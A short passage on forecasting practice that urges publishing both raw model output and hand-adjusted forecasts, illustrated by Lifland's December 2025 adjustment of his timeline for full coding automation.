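Forecasters who adjust a model's output by hand should publish both versions, so that readers can see how much their judgement changed the forecast. Lifland did this in December 2025. His model gave a median of late 2030 for full coding automation and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved these to mid-2032 and 2085, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which added 23 years to the 90th percentile.
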